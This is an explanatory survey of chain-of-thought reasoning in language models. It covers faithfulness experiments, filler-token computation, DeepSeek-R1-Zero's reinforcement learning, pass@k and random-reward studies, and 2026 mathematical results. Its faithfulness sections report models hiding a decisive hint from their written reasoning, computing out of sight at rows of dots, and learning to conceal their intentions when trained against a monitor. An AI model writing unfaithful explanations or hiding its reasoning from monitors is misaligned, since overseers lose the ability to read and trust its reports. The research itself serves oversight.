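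The paper's figures suggest a less definite threshold. PaLM with 62 billion weights tripled its score when it wrote out the steps. On a much simpler task, joining the last letters of two words, even the version with 8 billion weights improved from 2.6% to more than 18%. Compounding errors probably explain part of the pattern, as they do with long sums, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong.

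The threshold did not last long. In December 2022, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, trained T5 XXL, a smaller model with 11 billion weights, on solutions written out by large models. Its GSM8K score rose from 8.11% to 21.99% with solutions from PaLM, and to 18.42% with solutions from GPT-3. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) describes much the same method, with several different solutions to each training problem.

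A score of 22% is still far below PaLM's 57%, so size continued to matter. But some reasoning models with only 1.5 billion weights now write long chains of thought. In 2022 the researchers measured roughly how large a model trained on ordinary text had to be before eight examples in a prompt were enough. Their result is weak evidence of how large a model must be to work in steps at all.

### Influences that the text leaves out

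A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers usually don't know what that computation was, so they plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it.

Suppose a prompt contains several solved multiple-choice questions, and the right option is always A. If a model then picks A on a question where it would otherwise have picked C, the pattern must have influenced it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) inserted biasing features like this into example questions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that the models wrote plausible chains of thought that didn't mention these features.

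Anthropic repeated the idea with reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers put hints into the prompts and looked at the cases in which a model had relied on one:

*disclosure rate = answers that use the hint and mention it ÷ answers that use the hint*

Brauer and colleagues report that this rate was often below 20% but much higher in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the unfaithful chains in Anthropic's study tended to be the longer ones, so a long explanation was not a sign of honesty. It adds that earlier tests covered almost exclusively proprietary models or a single family of open ones, typically DeepSeek's. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also rationalised their answers to ordinary comparison questions with no planted hints.

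These experiments are good evidence that a chain of thought can omit a decisive influence, but weaker evidence about the steps the model does write. A model can take an answer from a hint in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. But in a long calculation, the model may have to write down its intermediate results to use them.

### Dots in place of words

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether writing out the steps helps only because it gives a model extra passes before it answers. They had the 137-billion-weight version of LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer instead. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% when it answered at once and 14.3% when it wrote the steps, so the extra passes alone didn't help. It scored only 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer, so seeing worked examples in the prompt wasn't enough either.

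Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can still work in place of written steps. They trained a four-layer transformer with only 34 million weights on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model is given a list such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and must determine whether any three entries add up to zero in each digit position, ignoring carries. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

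With 12 entries, models that produced dots before the answer scored 100%. Models that answered at once scored 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained five times as long. On a second puzzle, which involves matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 78.7% without dots, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps.

The dots give the model room to work in parallel. At each dot it can add one pair of entries, and in the next layer it can check whether a third entry completes the sum. The final position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. But every dot is identical, so a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written number can, and adding dots doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence. Pfau and colleagues point out that transformers with dots remain within TC⁰, so dots would not help with a long enough list of cup instructions.

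The small model learned to use dots only when half of its training examples showed written steps that could all be done independently. When the steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human explanations, nearly all the models failed to benefit from dots. Training on dots alone didn't work either. These results suggested that ordinary language models wouldn't benefit from dots, and in 2023 Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not.

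That has changed. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Greenblatt in which counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. They found similar effects in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve small systems of equations, such as finding 3*da* − 79 if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. (Here *da* is 81, so the answer is 164.) With meaningless filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to recall two facts and add them, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Qwen 3, with 480 billion weights, gained nothing on addition.

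The researchers then used the logit lens to read the internal states at the dots. On questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the answer depended on this content, they replaced the attention keys and values stored at the dots with those from a different question. On the equations, this changed DeepSeek's answer about 35% of the time, but produced the other question's answer in only 6% of cases. So the content stored at the dots affects the answer, but the model doesn't simply copy its answer from there.

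This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise models by reading their text, because a row of dots reveals nothing. However, an automatic procedure recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82–94% of cases without being given the correct ones. The tasks were chosen to have clear intermediate values, which may be harder to recover in more difficult problems.

### Steps that have nothing to do with the problem

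To study what happens when the written steps are wrong, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained transformers from scratch on problems a formal solver can check (*Beyond Semantics*, Kambhampati, 2025). The training data included the solver's steps between each problem and its solution. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached a correct solution through invalid steps.

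The group then trained other models on corrupted data, in which the steps had no relation to the problem. These models performed about as well as the models trained on correct steps, and better on problems unlike those in the training data. This fits an observation Li and colleagues mention, that prompting a model with examples containing incorrect steps still improves its answers.

The result shows that better scores after writing steps don't prove that a model follows them, but it doesn't show that models trained on sensible steps ignore them. Training on only irrelevant steps favors a method that doesn't rely on their content, while training on steps that contain useful results can favor using them. The tasks must also have been solvable without passing results through the text, whereas the models in the cups experiment couldn't solve theirs that way.

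### Which steps affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps matter in ordinary reasoning models. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in one step, then stopped the model and made it answer immediately. They recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with all earlier steps intact, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too:

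*score of a step = ½ × (size of the change with earlier steps intact + size of the change with earlier steps altered)*

The second part is there because a result may appear in several places, in which case altering one copy has no effect as long as the others are intact.

The researchers call a step "decorative" if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it shifts the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B, both recent models. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. But a few steps mattered a great deal. In a model with 7 billion weights, 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3.

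Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps and asking for the answer again preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the researchers removed steps from a finished chain, where a calculation may look superfluous because its result appears later, even though the model needed it to get there. A training experiment partly addresses this problem. After training on 300 shortened solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732 and still scored 88%, so about a third of its original text was unnecessary even while it was working out the answer.

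Zhao and colleagues also found a direction in the models' internal states that influences whether they use a step. They tested the 7-billion-weight model on cases where it had ignored an altered step. On one set of problems, adding this direction made the model follow the step in 55% of those cases, compared with 4% for a random direction. The evidence is less clear for making models ignore a step, because a random direction worked nearly as well in some of those tests.

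If the model is stopped straight after a step, its plans have no chance to take effect. A sentence like "let me convert this to decimal" contains no result, so it can hardly change an answer given immediately, but it may determine everything the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model continue. They took 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, by a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else. They discarded continuations whose replacement sentence meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets.

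Plans and changes of direction mattered most. Calculations mattered less, although they had ranked highest when the researchers forced an immediate answer. They probably mattered less because once a model has settled on a plan, it will do the calculation anyway, so deleting one sentence of it makes little difference.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, since each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In the 13th sentence of its reasoning, the model began converting the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which it worked out has 19 binary digits. It then detected the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and found the reason.

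Continuations that included the 13th sentence were right far more often than those that started before it. Forcing the model to answer immediately after it produced no such improvement. The sentence must therefore have helped by changing what the model wrote next, which is hard to explain if the later text was only for show. The study is small and the researchers call it preliminary, but it corrects a natural misreading of Zhao and colleagues' percentages, because a chain can be essential as a whole even if many of its sentences make no difference individually.

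Brauer and colleagues also provide some internal evidence. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its work on the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when it answered immediately. If the model had finished the calculation before describing it in the written steps, we would expect the later values to appear early. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers one task with a uniform format and the researchers didn't alter the written values.

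### When a model has no choice but to write

Hints and long calculations put very different demands on a model, which may explain why the results on faithfulness look contradictory. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, Emmons and colleagues argue that unless models get significant help, they struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues suggest asking whether the text lets a monitor catch bad behaviour, and worrying less about whether it fully describes the computation.

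The theory of written steps partly supports this. If a task needs more successive operations than a model's layers can perform, some intermediate results have to pass through the text, where a monitor can look for them. But the proofs don't require the text to be readable English, so a model could use a code. Baker and colleagues found that strong training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions while writing text that the monitor accepts. Models can also do more without written steps than they used to, as the results with dots show, so fewer tasks require them to write out intermediate results.

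Training may not encourage disclosure either. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. (How it makes the chains longer is a separate matter.)

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis would explain why irrelevant steps, dots and decorative sentences do so little harm. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, training gives a model a huge number of worked solutions, and the intermediate tokens make a suitable continuation more likely, much as mumbling related words can jog a person's memory. The model then assembles a plausible result.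 This would work best in mathematics and programming, where a checker can reward the right results during training.

*Position* (2025), a paper by his group, argues against calling these tokens thoughts because the name encourages people to assume that readable or correct steps cause correct solutions, and to treat the length of the text as a measure of effort. The evidence from hints and decorative steps makes this a sensible warning, regardless of one's view on retrieval.

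One of Kambhampati's arguments for the hypothesis is less convincing. He says it makes little sense for a language model to describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because that is much harder than guessing it. This is true if the model reasons elsewhere and the description is extra work, but if the model reasons by writing the steps, writing them makes the task easier. In the cups experiment, small transformers learned to write every intermediate order but could not learn to guess the final order.

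One way to test the hypothesis is to change a number the model has written. If a model solving the equations above writes that *da* is 81, a researcher can replace 81 with 91. A model that calculates with the number should now answer 194 instead of 164. A model that uses the text only as a cue for recall should still answer 164 or give an unrelated number. Zhao and colleagues' score doesn't show which of these is happening, because it measures whether the old answer becomes less likely, not whether the new answer follows from the altered step. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues, which found that a model with 1.5 billion weights does use its written intermediate values, though only after training on artificial tasks. The arithmetic that Claude does without writing out the steps passes a similar test, since replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to the one that follows from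 63.

Kambhampati could reply that such models retrieve small operations, such as doubling a number, and apply them to whatever the text contains. But if the pieces are that small and a model can combine them in new orders, it is hard to say how retrieval differs from reasoning. The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction if the pieces are long stretches of solutions.

In that case, models should fail on problems that need much longer chains than their training examples. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon". A model that had learned the general procedure should continue well past it, with only occasional mistakes. The cups experiment shows that transformers can follow a procedure instead of recalling whole solutions. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so there are about 6 × 10²⁰ possible lists of ten instructions, far too many for a model to store. But those models were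 trained only on this task, so we can't infer from them how a commercial model handles a geometry problem.

Newer models can solve longer problems. Kambhampati attributes this to more examples and better reward signals, but one would expect the same improvement if the models had learned general procedures. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how long the training examples were and be able to edit the models' chains of thought. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Even for its proof about unit distances, OpenAI released only a rewritten summary. Researchers have therefore done the step-by-step experiments on open models, and Quanta Magazine's interviewees, including the sceptics, accept that negative findings from those models may not hold for the strongest ones.

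## Reflection learned by trial and reward in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reinforcement learning is a large part of why reasoning models write long chains of thought, and the best-known account of how this happens comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in September. It describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which saw no worked solutions during reinforcement learning and only received rewards for its own answers, yet began to question and recheck its steps. The paper says that with the right incentives a model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", which popular accounts restate as R1-Zero having taught itself to reason.

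The more widely used DeepSeek-R1 also learned from thousands of prepared examples of readable reasoning, so R1-Zero is the cleaner test of that claim.

### One training step

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one that has only gone through pretraining, with 671 billion weights. Each training step used 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, which differed because the software picks each token partly at random.

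A program then rewarded each answer for a correct result and, with equal weight, for the required layout. Nothing graded the reasoning, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that such rewards don't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer. Guo and colleagues avoided a neural-network grader because models tend to exploit its flaws during long training.

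The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question:

*advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

With four answers instead of 16, and ignoring the layout reward, the possible cases are:

| Right answers | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
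|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the update. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a small penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

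The model gets no information about which part of an answer earned the reward. A pointless "wait" in a correct solution gains probability along with the step that solved the problem, and the useful steps gain more consistently than the useless ones only over many answers. If every answer in the group is wrong, as in the first row of the table, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right.

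### A rising score and an "aha moment"

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. Memorised problems can't explain the whole improvement, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff date of the base model's training text.

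The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Reflective words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

The paper's most famous example comes from an intermediate version of the model. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again. The researchers say that this let them witness "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". The printed excerpt shows the model going back over its work, but it doesn't show that doing so helped, because the new attempt begins by repeating a squaring step the model had already taken and the excerpt ends before any answer.

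A change in the length limit may also explain why the use of "wait" rose so suddenly. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit. Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both score and length at that step to this change. The surge in "wait" came at about the same time, and a model that can write longer answers has more chances to use the word.

### Reflection in the base model

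R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already showed self-reflection, which suggests that R1-Zero did not discover it during this training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the base model on 500 competition problems, checked its answers for self-reflection using a list of phrases and a second language model as judge, and found a fair amount. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

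An appendix to DeepSeek's paper suggests that this came from the base model's training text, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model had seen many reasoning traces, which let it generate plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. This explanation is much closer to the critics' view than the main text's language about self-evolution is.

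R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, and it solved most of the problems that the base model had got wrong. To see whether the reflection helped, Liu and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question in a set and compared the answers that contained reflection with the rest. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This is only weak evidence that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly.

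*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this because the researchers changed a model's habits before training it with reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A Qwen and a Llama base model, each with three billion weights, were similarly bad at the game at first. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

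The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four considerably more often than Llama. The researchers then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, written by a Claude model, and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples reached wrong answers, so it can't have learned correct solutions from them. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text didn't help.

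When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen at first made explicit remarks such as "which is too high" but later just tried one combination after another, so counting reflective words can miss checking that a model does without comment. Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama further pretraining on mathematical web text selected for these habits, and it again caught up with Qwen. The experiments cover one game and small models, but they offer a good explanation of how training works here, which is that pretraining text supplies the habits and rewards make the useful ones more common.

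### Why the answers grew longer

Liu and colleagues found another possible cause of the longer answers in the training objective. As usually implemented, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens:

*push on each token ∝ advantage ÷ length of the answer*

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000. Each token in the longer answer is then penalized only a tenth as strongly, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, short ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

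The researchers removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's answers still got longer as its rewards rose, but no longer kept growing after the improvement slowed. Its wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

It isn't clear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in DeepSeek's paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by its length. Liu and colleagues' measurements also show that R1-Zero's right answers grew about as much as its wrong ones, from an average of 621 characters to 4,965. The bias favours short right answers, so it could only have lengthened them indirectly, through habits the model picked up from its wrong ones. Growing length is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to think more deeply, but the bias is probably not the only reason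 for the growth.

### Finding solutions more often, or finding new ones

Even if the habits came from pretraining, the trained model might use them to solve problems that were beyond the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model gets *k* attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then:

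*pass@k for one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly fail on one attempt, but has a 99% chance of passing with 256.

Consider a test with only two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
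| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

If each model gets one attempt, training appears to have nearly tripled the model's ability. With 256 attempts, the base model solves more, because training made a solution to A more common and eliminated the solution to B. Curves that cross like this as *k* grows suggest that training has selected among solutions the base model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues saw such crossings on every benchmark they tried, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version did. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256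 kept falling.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting it within 1,000 attempts. The researchers therefore read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems those models had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one correct answer reached through valid reasoning, as did five of six AIME problems. The crossings also appeared in programming, where a guess has practically no chance of passing all the tests.

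In a smaller check on two AIME problems, they found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it was most likely to write itself. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

These results are convincing for the models tested, none of which was R1-Zero. But a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right, so raising its frequency to 90% is a large practical gain. What a model "can" do also depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct proof.

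They also left open whether longer training could enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot. ProRL, another 2025 paper, reports that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can do this when problems follow a planned sequence.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this should be possible because training improves small subtasks the model can already solve sometimes, and the model can then combine them into solutions absent from the base model. As a rough illustration, suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem in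 36% of attempts, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

Whether training "creates" or "selects" abilities therefore depends partly on whether one counts steps or whole solutions. The reports of rising pass@k and the reports of crossings can both be right. Studies that report rising pass@k have often used artificial puzzles, where researchers can control which steps a model already knows. The crossings come from standard benchmarks and mostly from fairly short training runs.

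### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, uninformative rewards might work too. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model, improved little or got worse under random rewards, and the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

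The review describes three competing explanations. One is that the clipping rule favours whatever the model already tends to write, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) accordingly proposes that random rewards push Qwen2.5 towards retrieving stored answers. The third explanation is that the model was already strong enough. Its supporters argue that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

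*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tried to avoid memorization by training on contest questions that the researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with each reward decided by a coin toss. When an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning came before the random tokens, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different with the random tokens alone. The training contained no mathematics, so it must have drawn out an ability the model already had.

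Part of what such training draws out may be just the right way to respond to a prompt. Liu and colleagues tested a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on five benchmarks. It averaged 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt format and 33.1% with only the question. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% with either prompt. A researcher who used DeepSeek's format throughout would credit the training with about 32 points, although removing the format raised the score by 25 points without any training.

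These results are a reason to distrust large gains measured on Qwen models with old benchmarks, a setup used in much of the research in this area. They don't mean that R1-Zero could have learned from random rewards. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama are also a reason for caution about such gains. Reinforcement learning raised a small Llama model's average score from 3.3% to only 6.8%, but after extra pretraining on mathematics, the same method raised it from 6.0% to 14.8%.

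### Steering a base model at chosen moments

The evidence so far comes from what models write. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) intervenes on models' internal states to test whether a base model already has the means to check a result or change its approach, and only needs to learn when to use them.

They first averaged a reasoning model's internal state over each sentence of its chains of thought, then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. The autoencoder had only 5 to 15 entries instead of the usual thousands or millions, so each entry had to represent a broad type of step, such as verifying an intermediate result. Next, they found places where the base model and the reasoning model would produce different next tokens. For each type of step, they trained one vector that, when added to the base model's internal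 state, makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

The two models then worked together. The base model wrote the answer. Whenever they disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which type of step was due, and the software added the matching vector to the base model. The researchers measured the result as follows:

*gap recovered = (score with steering − base score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base score)*

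The table compares two reasoning models that started from Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Reasoning model | Test | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
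| R1-Distill | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| R1-Distill | MATH-500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average across four pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning, while changing only 5–12% of the tokens. It recovered about 11% across four distilled pairs. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation adds something new to a model while reinforcement learning mostly doesn't, though Venhoff and colleagues admit that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

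The controls are good. When the type of step was chosen at random, recovery fell to 20–28% of the gap. Random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than without steering. Steering at random positions hurt the smaller of two models and recovered only 28% of the gap in the larger one.

But the steered base model still relies on a fully trained reasoning model, which runs alongside it and decides when it should check its work and what kind of step comes next. Those decisions are arguably a large part of reasoning well, since a model that can check a result but doesn't recognize when to do so will leave many errors uncorrected. Recovery was also lower on harder problems in the larger models, so the method may miss more of what matters in those cases.

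Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) reached a similar result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by changing only tokens, not internal states. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

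Forcing the base model to begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain, a surprisingly large effect for one word. Most of the rest came from later choices that no simple rule could replace. The trained model wrote "wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but inserting reflective words by fixed rules didn't produce the same benefit. The benefit seems to depend on where the word appears, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' test of random positions.

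Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the selection idea, that training just makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. Their sampling method aimed to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This raised the score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME. The trained model's choices therefore contain information about which answers are right, beyond how likely the base model was to give them.

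Their mixed model also avoided some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had found. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. Accuracy can evidently improve without that much loss of variety, although running two models at once takes too much compute to be a practical remedy.

### What is left of "it taught itself to reason"

R1-Zero received no worked solutions during reinforcement learning and no reward for reflecting. It improved greatly, and the improvement extended to an olympiad that the base model could not have seen. Liu and colleagues' doubts about the "aha moment" don't change these facts.

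Still, it is more accurate to say that R1-Zero learned by trial and error when to use ways of working it had mostly picked up from text than to say that it "taught itself." The model did not invent reflection, because its training text already contained reasoning written by people and other AI systems. The prompt also told it to reason before answering, and DeepSeek supplied thousands of questions with checkable answers. Llama's failure on Countdown suggests that the same rewards would have achieved far less with a base model that lacked these reasoning habits.

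It is still unclear whether that is all the model learned. It is about 20 times as large as the largest model that Venhoff and colleagues steered, and its score rose much more than that of Zhang and colleagues' small Qwen model. The calculation with 20 steps suggests that a long training run could have built solutions that the base model would not have produced in any realistic number of attempts.

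The mechanism behind reflection is less clear than the training. Venhoff and colleagues can make a base model check its work by adding a vector, but this doesn't explain what the model computes when it compares a result with the problem and finds a mismatch.

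## Proofs of open problems in 2026, and failures on simple puzzles

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions with known answers, but in 2026 models began to solve open problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which stems from a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In October, OpenAI published a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), this implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than one standard approximation method is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm can. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Yet in 2025, researchers at Apple had reported that reasoning models fail on simple puzzles sold as toys.

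### How many pairs of points can be one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until a longer distance between its points became 1. In an ordinary grid, a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the order and signs of the steps can vary. Each pair is shared by two points, so shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives about 8*n* pairs.

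The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of directions:

*directions = 4 × 2^t, for a product of t different primes of this kind*

Including 17 gives 1,105 and 32 directions. But the distance also grows, and the grid has to be large enough to contain it. The best balance gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. The best upper bound, from 1984, is roughly *n*^(4/3), which is far too high to rule out a better arrangement.

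OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gives no value for δ, but a simplified version by nine mathematicians gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, reached 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). If one takes *C* as the natural logarithm of 2 and ignores smaller terms, even with Sawin's value the arrangements overtake the grid only when *n* has about 10²¹ digits, so nobody could have found such a counterexample by drawing points or checking small cases by computer.

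### Trading the grid for larger number systems

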